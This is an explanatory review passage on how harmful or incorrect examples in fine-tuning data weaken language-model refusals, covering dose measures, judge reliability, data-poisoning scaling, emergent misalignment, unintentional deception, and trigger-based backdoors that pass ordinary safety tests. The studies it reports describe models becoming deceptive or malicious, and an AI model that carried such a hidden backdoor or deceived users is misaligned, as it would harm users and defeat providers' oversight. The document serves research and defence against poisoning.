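# Small Shares of Harmful Examples in Benign Fine-Tuning Data

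## Customer fine-tuning and three measures of harmful data

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that dataset usually pairs requests with the answers the model should learn to give. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contract summaries, or a shop on its past replies to customers. Before release, developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse, most of all when the dataset contains harmful examples, which are pairs where the answer complies with a request that a safety-trained model should refuse.

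A customer's fine-tuning data may contain a few harmful examples among thousands of benign ones, which have no harmful request or answer. Someone may have planted the harmful examples, or the customer may have collected them by accident without checking. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider accidents more common in their survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Either way, the company that offers the fine-tuning needs to know how much a handful of harmful examples reduces the model's safety, and whether a large amount of benign data weakens their effect.

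### From upload to deployment

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the customer never holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The customer supplies the data and the provider does the training. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones. The customer uploads the examples, picks a model and starts a job, which takes minutes or hours. The result is a private version that the customer can use like any other model.

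Providers can check for harm before and after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for models of the GPT-4 and GPT-4o generation. Before training, an automatic system screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any of these exceeds a set severity. After training, another system holds simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft blocks deployment if the rate of harmful output is too high. Customers can't change the thresholds.

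According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft, however, extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for its current customers, its employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

### What happens during training

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the weights so that the answers in the dataset become more probable, given the requests. For *m* examples, it looks for the change in weights Δθ that solves

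$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, *u* for the user's request, *a* for the target answer and *s* for the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Every example contributes one term to the sum, and the formula does not distinguish harmful examples from benign ones.

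The program processes the dataset in batches. For each batch, it computes how the weights should move to fit the examples, then moves them by an amount that depends on the learning rate. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, so the number of updates in an epoch is the number of examples divided by the batch size. OpenAI lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, or leave all of them on automatic. Many experiments also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of small matrices for each chosen layer. That often means training less than 1% of the parameters, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

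In this setting, a model refuses when it writes that it can't help and leaves out what the user asked for. A provider may also run a separate filter, but the refusal comes from the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can compromise a model's safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate is the fraction of answers that scored 5.

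They also fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Neither dataset was designed to cause harm, but the rate still rose, by a much smaller amount.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
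| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training.)

The smallest GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's fine-tuning used ten examples in batches of ten over five epochs, which made five weight updates, while its safety training had used thousands or millions of data points. The test requests did not overlap with the training data, so the models had learned something more general than ten answers. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes rather shallow changes to a model.

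They offered two possible reasons for the benign result. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Later work supports the finding, but the results vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times per model and dataset, and measured harm rose substantially in every case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found mixed results across four models and five benign datasets. One model, Qwen-4B, gave harmful answers to 27.0% of safety questions before fine-tuning and 8.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

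Benign data has its own effect, and the direction of that effect can vary. An experiment that adds a small number of harmful examples therefore needs a control run on the same benign data alone. Otherwise, researchers would attribute harm from ordinary fine-tuning to the harmful examples.

The 2023 experiments also leave a large gap because their datasets were either entirely harmful or entirely benign. It's not obvious what to expect from a customer's file with a few harmful examples among benign ones. Each update averages over a batch, so benign examples reduce the weight of harmful ones, and benign updates in between might undo some of the damage. But ordinary benign examples contain no refusals, so a thousand cooking questions don't teach a model to refuse a request for malware. If they resemble Alpaca, they may weaken the model's refusals a little further.

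### Share, count and exposures

Testing for dilution requires three quantities that are easy to confuse. The harmful share is the number of harmful examples divided by the number of all examples in the dataset. Papers also call it the poisoning rate or the harmful ratio, and Huang and colleagues write it as *p*. The harmful count is the number of distinct harmful examples. Harmful exposures are the number of times that training processes a harmful example, including repeats over epochs:

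exposures = dataset size × harmful share × epochs

A dataset of 5,000 examples with a harmful share of 0.5% contains 25 harmful examples, which gives 125 exposures in total over five epochs of training. Adding 45,000 benign examples lowers the share to 0.05%, but the count is still 25 and five epochs still give 125 exposures.

| Dataset | Examples | Epochs | Share | Count | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
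| Starting point | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 25 | 125 |
| 45,000 benign examples added | 50,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 25 | 125 |
| Harmful examples replace benign ones | 5,000 | 5 | 5% | 250 | 1,250 |
| Training stops after one epoch | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 25 | 25 |

The 45,000 extra examples should help a great deal if the damage depends on the share of harmful examples, but hardly at all if it depends on their count or on exposures. Researchers disagree about which measure matters, and the third row shows part of the difficulty. Raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the count and the exposures, so such an experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

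The three measures also differ when examples are duplicated. A file of 5,000 examples that contains 25 copies of one harmful example has the same share and exposures as the starting point, but only one distinct harmful example.

Adding benign data also increases the number of training updates if the number of epochs stays the same. With batches of 50, five epochs take 500 updates on the original dataset and 5,000 on the enlarged one. The same 125 harmful exposures are then spread over ten times as many updates, so the average batch holds 0.025 harmful examples instead of 0.25. If the provider instead stopped after 500 updates, training would cover only half of the enlarged dataset, and the expected number of harmful exposures would drop to about 12 or 13. When a paper reports adding benign data but doesn't report epochs or updates, readers can't tell whether the number of harmful exposures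 changed too.

Models can also learn different amounts from the same number of exposures. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same Alpaca data generally led to more harm with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

The share of harmful examples can be misleading on its own, as two published setups show. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,000 examples and 20 epochs. At a harmful share of 10%, such a run includes 100 harmful examples and 2,000 harmful exposures. The ten-example run in the 2023 work had a harmful share of 100%, which is ten times as high, but only 50 harmful exposures, which is one fortieth as many.

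A plot of measured harm against any of these quantities is a dose curve. The GPT-3.5 results from 2023 appear to lie on the flat top of one, since raising the number of harmful examples from 10 to 100 changed the rate by three percentage points. Experiments with small doses in mostly benign data are more informative, but their results depend heavily on how the experimenter measures harm.

### Measuring the damage

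The simplest outcome is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which in most of this work is compliance with a harmful request. Some experiments plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In those experiments, an attack succeeds when the hidden behaviour appears, even if the prompt is not a harmful request.

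Both rates treat every answer as a yes or a no. Graded scores try to capture how harmful an answer is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a widely used one, with 313 test prompts and a language model as judge. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse.) The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is

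$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. If a model instead gives a vague answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.375. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a complete success.

Differences of this kind persist when scores are averaged. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the GPT-4 judge from the 2023 fine-tuning work overstated it by 0.21. StrongREJECT's own judge was off by about 0.01. Those answers came from jailbreak prompts, which tend to make models less coherent, so subtracting 0.21 from a fine-tuning result would not reliably correct it. The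 harmfulness rate in the 2023 work is also stricter than an average because it counts only answers with the top score.

More recent comparisons also found that results depend on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three judging procedures to one benchmark and got average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on the same human-labelled answers, using the same general-purpose language model for the five that need one. The judges still disagreed, partly because they define success differently. On one of the two test sets, humans had labelled as failures about a third of the answers that one judge classified as successful.

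Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these answers unsafe. A model that can no longer hold a conversation can therefore look dangerous. A model can also comply with a request harmlessly, for instance by explaining the risks, which counts against it on a refusal measure but not on a harmfulness measure. For the smallest model in the study, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on.

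The choice of test questions can reverse a result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-8B on school mathematics, the model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, although the same judge scored both.

These are good reasons not to infer a trend from one paper's result at a 1% share and another's at 5%. Each result depends on the judge and the prompts as well as on the data. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because a judge that scores too high will probably do so at every dose, provided that the answers stay coherent. But small differences within an experiment may still be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), and the fraction of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.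 If a paper reports from a single run that a few harmful examples added five points, chance could account for the whole increase.

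## Experiments that raise the harmful share at a fixed dataset size

The simplest way to measure how a model's harmfulness changes with the share of harmful training examples is to fix the size of the dataset and replace increasing numbers of benign examples with harmful ones. The model, the learning rate and the number of updates stay the same, so the experimenter can attribute a rise in harm to the replacement.

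### Early sweeps on Llama-2

Huang and colleagues include one such sweep in their survey. They took a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and safety-trained it for 50 epochs on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs on another 1,000 examples. The benign examples came from SST2, a standard set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The harmful ones came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labeled for harm. Finally, they counted how many of the model's answers a BeaverTails moderation model classified as harmful.

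Harm rose substantially with the harmful share, while accuracy on the film reviews barely changed. Huang and colleagues repeated the runs on a model with no safety training. The safety-trained model did slightly better until the harmful share was high enough to cancel its advantage.

Huang and colleagues had done the safety training themselves, so they could also measure how much of its effect remained. As the harmful share rose, the model assigned lower probability to the safe answers from that training. In separate runs on harmful data alone, it assigned higher probability to harmful answers, including ones it had not been trained on. Runs on film reviews alone hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers. Training on sentiment labels therefore seems to reduce safety much less than training on Alpaca's general instructions did in 2023, and most of the rise in this sweep probably came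 from the harmful examples. The small learning rate may also have helped preserve safety, since they chose it partly because it kept fine-tuning from raising harm very much.

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) ran a similar sweep and published the score at each harmful share. They took both the harmful and the benign examples from BeaverTails and kept the total at 3,000. They used LoRA to train Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, for four epochs. A moderation model again counted the harmful answers. They measured usefulness with BLEURT, an automatic score of how similar the model's answers to benign questions were to reference answers. Each score is the average of three runs.

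| Harmful share | Harmful count | Harmful exposures | Harmful answers | Similarity to reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 1,200 | 35.2% | 0.508 |
| 15% | 450 | 1,800 | 37.3% | 0.507 |
| 20% | 600 | 2,400 | 39.4% | 0.505 |
| 25% | 750 | 3,000 | 39.9% | 0.506 |
| 30% | 900 | 3,600 | 40.9% | 0.504 |

Tripling the share of harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.7 points, with most of the rise coming before the share reached 20%. The last two changes in the rate are about as small as the variation between repeated runs, so the curve may be flat by that point. Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, gave more harmful answers at every share, but its rate rose even less, from 40.5% at a 10% share to 43.8% at 25%.

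The 900 harmful examples in the 30% dataset added only about nine percentage points to the share of harmful answers. When Choi and colleagues removed every example labelled harmful and trained on the rest, the model still gave harmful answers to 32.0% of the test questions. They suspect that some examples labelled benign also do damage, and their automatic filter, which doesn't rely on the labels, led to a slightly safer model at 29.6%. The choice of dataset also made a large difference. When they trained on 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, an unknown share of which are harmful, only 18.7% of answers were harmful.

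In both experiments, the model performed its ordinary task about as well as before. Choi and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.504 at a 30% share, compared with 0.511 after training on benign examples alone. This makes sense because an answer to a harmful question teaches the model nothing false about film reviews, and the dataset still contains hundreds of examples of the customer's task. But a customer who tests only that task won't notice that the model has stopped refusing harmful questions, and neither will a provider who relies on the customer to notice problems.

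### Shares of 0.5% to 2% on 24 models

The smallest dose in the sweep by Choi and colleagues was 300 harmful examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested doses as small as 25 in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on datasets of 5,000 examples with harmful shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and came from eight families: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, three of Llama and one of Yi. All had been through safety training.

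Each run lasted five epochs with batches of four examples. To save memory, Bowen and colleagues used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The harmful examples came from a pool of 100 pairs they selected from a public safety dataset, so the 2% runs used the whole pool.

| Harmful share | Harmful count | Harmful exposures | Batches with a harmful example, at most |
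|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5% | 25 | 125 | 1 in 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 250 | 1 in 25 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 375 | 1 in 17 |
| 2% | 100 | 500 | 2 in 25 |

At the lowest non-zero share, at least 49 of every 50 updates use only benign examples. If benign updates can undo the damage from harmful ones, there are plenty of them to do so at this share.

After every epoch, Bowen and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful requests covering six types of harm. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT. The researchers defined the learned score as the model's score after that epoch minus its score before fine-tuning, so a model that went from 0.05 to 0.35 would have a learned score of 0.30.

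Higher shares generally led to more harm. Bowen and colleagues plot the curve for each model family but publish exact results only for the effect of model size. They also used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT models on data with the same harmful shares.

For the benign data in this experiment, Bowen and colleagues sampled fragments from 10,000 books and cut each fragment in two, with the first part as the user's message and the second as the answer. A model that trains on these examples learns to continue a text. Most customers upload other kinds of data, such as questions with answers or documents with summaries. In the mixed datasets, the harmful examples were practically the only ones in which a user asked for help, and the assistant complied in all of them. That may have made compliance unusually easy to learn. But ordinary instructions might have weakened the refusals further,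 as Alpaca did in 2023. Every run used the same kind of benign text, so the sweep can't test either possibility.

The learned score is measured against the model before fine-tuning, not the model fine-tuned at a 0% harmful share, so it also includes any harm caused by the book passages alone. Comparing each point on the curve with the one at 0% shows what the harmful examples added.

### Larger models and the Gemma-2 exception

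Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models learn more from the same harmful data. They fitted a regression that can be written as

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \gamma_{\text{share}} + \beta \log N$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. Each family and each harmful share gets its own constant, so β compares larger and smaller models of the same family at the same share. A positive β means that the larger models learned more harm.

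After five epochs, β was 0.063 (standard error 0.020, p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters learned about 0.15 more harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this gap appeared in the first two epochs, with β at 0.037 after one and 0.062 after two.

Two repeats of the experiment tested other kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one, the bad examples were hostile commentary about a politician. The other planted a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when a trigger appears.

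| Behaviour | β after one epoch | β after five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

All the estimates point the same way, but the evidence for the backdoor is weak.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of model size. Larger models may learn more from each example, whether it is harmful or not, or their safety training may be easier to remove. They suggest testing whether model size affects harmful behaviour more than benign behaviour. If it does, that would favour the second explanation.

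The scoring could also account for part of the effect. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more specific and convincing answers, and larger models tend to write better answers. A large model and a small one could therefore refuse equally often after fine-tuning and still get different scores, so β isn't a pure measure of lost refusals. The distinction may not matter much to a provider, because more competent harmful answers are also more dangerous.

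Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, went against the trend, with its larger versions learning less harm than its smaller ones. With eight families, one could easily look unusual by chance, and Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma-2 only after seeing the results. They therefore used a Bayesian method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average of all families. After this correction, the slope for harmful requests after five epochs was still negative, at -0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. Another correction put it at -0.122 (95% interval -0.207 to -0.035).

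The exception is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The smallest Gemma-2 model, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the family may have an unusually fragile small model instead of unusually robust large ones. Bowen and colleagues also mention distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. When they left Gemma-2 out, the size effect after five epochs was statistically significant for all three behaviours, including the backdoor. A provider can expect larger models to be more vulnerable on average, but can't predict from a particular model's size how it will respond.

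The size effect would matter less if it vanished at low shares. To check, Bowen and colleagues ran another regression, with *p* for the harmful share:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \log p + \beta_3 \log N \times \log p$$

A positive β₃ means that the gap between large and small models narrows as the share falls. For harmful requests, β₃ was 0.074 after one epoch (p = 0.001), so the gap narrowed. After five epochs it was 0.003 (p = 0.889), with no sign that the gap depended on the share. For political bias, β₃ was -0.064 (p = 0.024), so the gap grew as the share fell.

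Bowen and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, and the lowest harmful share in it is 0.5%. They expect future models to be vulnerable at shares well below that, because larger models need less harmful data to reach the same level of harm. That seems plausible, but it extrapolates to both larger models and smaller shares. They also point out that someone who plants harmful text on the web for a developer to collect might achieve a share orders of magnitude lower than those tested.

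All of their models date from 2024 or earlier, and experiments that measure lost refusals across a range of harmful shares below 1% are hard to find for newer models. Some later work tests low shares for other behaviours. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for instance, the success rate of a targeted behaviour in reasoning models rose from 0% on clean data to over 80% at a 2% share, with no loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

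### Broad misalignment from partly incorrect data

Other sweeps use wrong answers, such as bad medical advice or code with security holes, to requests that aren't obviously harmful. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 with insecure code, and researchers usually call it emergent misalignment.

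In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much of a dataset has to be correct to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the fraction that was incorrect. One set of runs mixed secure and insecure code, and another mixed correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions unrelated to the training data, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

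Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect. With code, it appeared only at 75%, and the effect was mild. These shares correspond to 1,500 and 4,500 incorrect examples, far more than the maximum of 100 harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so it seems to help cause the misalignment.

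With only 5% incorrect data, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. So the incorrect data changed the model well before the test questions could detect it, though that doesn't mean a model trained on 5% incorrect data is dangerous. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier work on data poisoning had changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

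Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a larger version of the same test. They also used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, and trained for one epoch with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers incorrect. The data covered code, finance, health and law. In every domain except code, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

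In their conclusion, Ouyang and colleagues write that both performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is incorrect. Their own results don't support this. On questions unrelated to the training data, they report the percentage of answers that a judge rated as evil:

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
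|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

For code, the judge found no evil answers at any share. The table for health repeats the finance figures, apparently by mistake, so it provides no evidence about health. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant.

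Performance within each subject gives only slightly more support to the dramatic version. At 10% incorrect data, the judge rated 3% of the code answers as poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. It found no dangerous answers in finance, health or law. Answers did become less impressive, though. In finance, the original model got the top rating on 89 of 100 questions, while the model trained with 10% obviously incorrect data got it on 16. The model trained with 50% incorrect data got it on 17, so the number of top ratings hardly depended on the share of incorrect data in that range.

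A likely explanation is that fine-tuning itself changed how the model answered. Ouyang and colleagues could have checked this by fine-tuning on only correct answers, but the 100% correct point in their graphs is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the incorrect answers with the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of data.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much lower threshold for dishonesty in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed incorrect medical advice into Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the mixture. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. For example, a model that knows a product contains harmful substances might have to play a salesperson and answer a customer's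 question about the product.

At a 1% share, Qwen's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. With 10,000 Alpaca examples, 1% is about 100 pieces of bad advice. Both drops are larger relative to a control model that Hu and colleagues trained on ordinary data alone, because that training had raised the honesty scores. At a 2% share, Llama's score fell by 10% relative to the original model and by about 40% relative to the control.

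Another benchmark, DeceptionBench, checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that Qwen becomes more deceptive at 2% incorrect data and Llama at around 30%. Qwen's deception rate does rise fairly steadily, from 18.9% in the control to 22.8% at a 2% share and 26.3% at 20%. Llama's results are much less regular:

| Incorrect share | Llama-3.1-8B deception rate |
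|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 25.7% |
| 5% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 26.7% |

The rate falls back almost to the control level at 50%, which should not happen if 30% were a real threshold. Chance could explain the whole pattern. The evidence for damage at 1% therefore depends on the honesty benchmark and is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

As in the sweeps that measured lost refusals, standard tests did not reveal the problem. Both models did about as well on general knowledge, mathematics and programming with 20% incorrect data as with none. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, describes a similar pattern, in which dishonesty becomes less severe as the share falls but persists at low shares.

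### Why the thresholds differ

The share of wrong examples that seems harmless ranges from a fifth of the dataset, judging by the GPT-4o studies alone, to less than 1%, judging by the honesty results alone.

| Experiment | Incorrect data | Effect | Lowest share with the effect | Incorrect examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health advice | Broad misalignment | 25% | 1,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Code | Broad misalignment | 75% | 4,500 |
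| Ouyang and colleagues | Financial or legal advice | Broad misalignment | 75% | 4,500 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Code | Broad misalignment | None up to 90% | None up to 5,400 |
| Hu and colleagues | Medical advice | Less honesty under pressure | 1% | About 100 |

The range of shares in each experiment explains little of this gap. Wang and colleagues tested shares as low as 5% and Ouyang and colleagues as low as 10%, and neither group found broad misalignment at its lowest share. Their thresholds are therefore above the lowest shares tested, although they are coarse, since Ouyang and colleagues tested nothing between 50% and 75%. Hu and colleagues, however, found an effect on honesty even at the lowest share they report, so the true threshold for that effect could be below 1%.

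The share of harmful examples needed probably depends heavily on which behaviour is measured. Harmful examples demonstrate compliance with harmful requests, which is exactly what a refusal test measures. A model trained on incorrect health advice has to generalise much further to give a malicious answer to a question about ruling the world. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one when they fine-tuned it on incorrect data. So broad misalignment isn't just a result of losing refusals, and there's no reason to expect the two to appear at the same share.

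The threshold also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues used the same model, dataset size and questions for health and code, yet one threshold was three times the other. The rest of each mixture consisted of correct answers to the same kind of question, which may have offered some protection because they directly contradict the incorrect ones. When Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment almost disappeared. Alpaca's cooking tips and grammar exercises don't correct bad medical advice in the same way, and a model doesn't learn to refuse from book passages. This would fit the low threshold for honesty, but that experiment also used different models and a different test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

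Some measured thresholds may be high because the test questions miss the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Under a system prompt about coding, however, it gave misaligned answers, and these became more frequent as the share of insecure code rose.

The figures of 25% and 75% are no reason for a provider to worry less about lost refusals. They apply to a different behaviour and come mostly from experiments in which the benign data counteract the incorrect examples.

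### Share and count rise together

When the dataset size is fixed, raising the share of harmful examples also raises their count and the number of times the model sees them during training. Such experiments can therefore show that more harmful data does more damage, but not which of these three changes is responsible.

More careful statistics can't solve this. If a dataset has *D* examples and *k* of them are harmful, the share is *p* = *k*/*D*, and

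$$\log p = \log k - \log D$$

Bowen and colleagues always used 5,000 examples, so log *D* is constant. If they had used the count of harmful examples instead of the share in their second regression, the other coefficients would have absorbed the constant and the equation would have fitted the data exactly as well. The same is true of exposures, which are five times the count.

Their 2% datasets contain 100 harmful examples, as would a 10% dataset of the size Huang and colleagues used. The two should do similar damage if only the count matters, but the 10% dataset should do much more if the share matters. The results don't show which is true, because the two experiments also differ in their models, benign data, learning rates and judges.

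As a control for their filter, Choi and colleagues removed as many examples at random as the filter did, which lowers the number of harmful examples but leaves their share about the same. Harm fell at every share, by between 1.8 and 3.4 points. At a 30% share, it fell from 40.9% to 37.5%. The share therefore can't be the only thing that matters. But random removal also takes away benign examples and shortens the training, and either of these could have reduced the harm.

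A provider's limit of, say, "no more than 0.5%" would make sense if damage depends on the share of harmful examples. If damage depends on their count, the limit protects large datasets poorly, since it would allow 250 harmful examples among 50,000 but only 25 among 5,000. To tell which matters more, researchers have to vary the amounts of benign and harmful data separately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) did this and found that the count was the main factor.

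## Experiments that add benign data to a fixed number of harmful examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues kept the number of harmful examples fixed while adding benign data. Their best-known result concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The team also ran fine-tuning experiments to test whether refusals are equally easy to undermine.

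### The same harmful count in up to 100,000 examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, to comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Each dataset contained some harmful requests with the trigger, which the assistant answered, and an equal number without it, which the assistant refused. Ordinary instructions and answers made up the rest. With 20 triggered examples, the datasets had this composition:

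| Dataset size | Triggered requests, answered | Untriggered harmful requests, refused | Ordinary instructions | Share of triggered examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 960 | 2% | about 31 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 9,960 | 0.2% | about 313 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 99,960 | 0.02% | 3,125 |

The matching refusals teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Without them, it might learn to comply with every harmful request, and the behaviour would no longer be hidden. The number of refusals also stays fixed as the dataset grows, so all of the added data are ordinary instructions.

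The model trained for one epoch, in batches of 32 and at a constant learning rate. It processed each example once, so the number of harmful exposures equals the number of harmful examples. The experiment separates the effect of these two numbers from the effect of the harmful share, but it can't show whether 20 harmful examples repeated five times do as much damage as 100 different ones.

For the harmful requests, the team started from the StrongREJECT questions and had a language model write 2,000 more like them. They kept only questions that Llama refused before fine-tuning, and removed training questions that were too similar to the test questions. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was a refusal. The team trained five models for most settings and compared the medians.

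How often the attack succeeded depended mostly on the number of triggered examples. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If success had depended on the share of triggered examples, the larger dataset would have needed 100 times as many of them for the same effect.

The models otherwise kept refusing. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 had the trigger, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those that contained a similar phrase instead, and all of those that contained neither. A provider who tested this model only on ordinary harmful requests would have missed the problem.

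### A fitted curve for Llama

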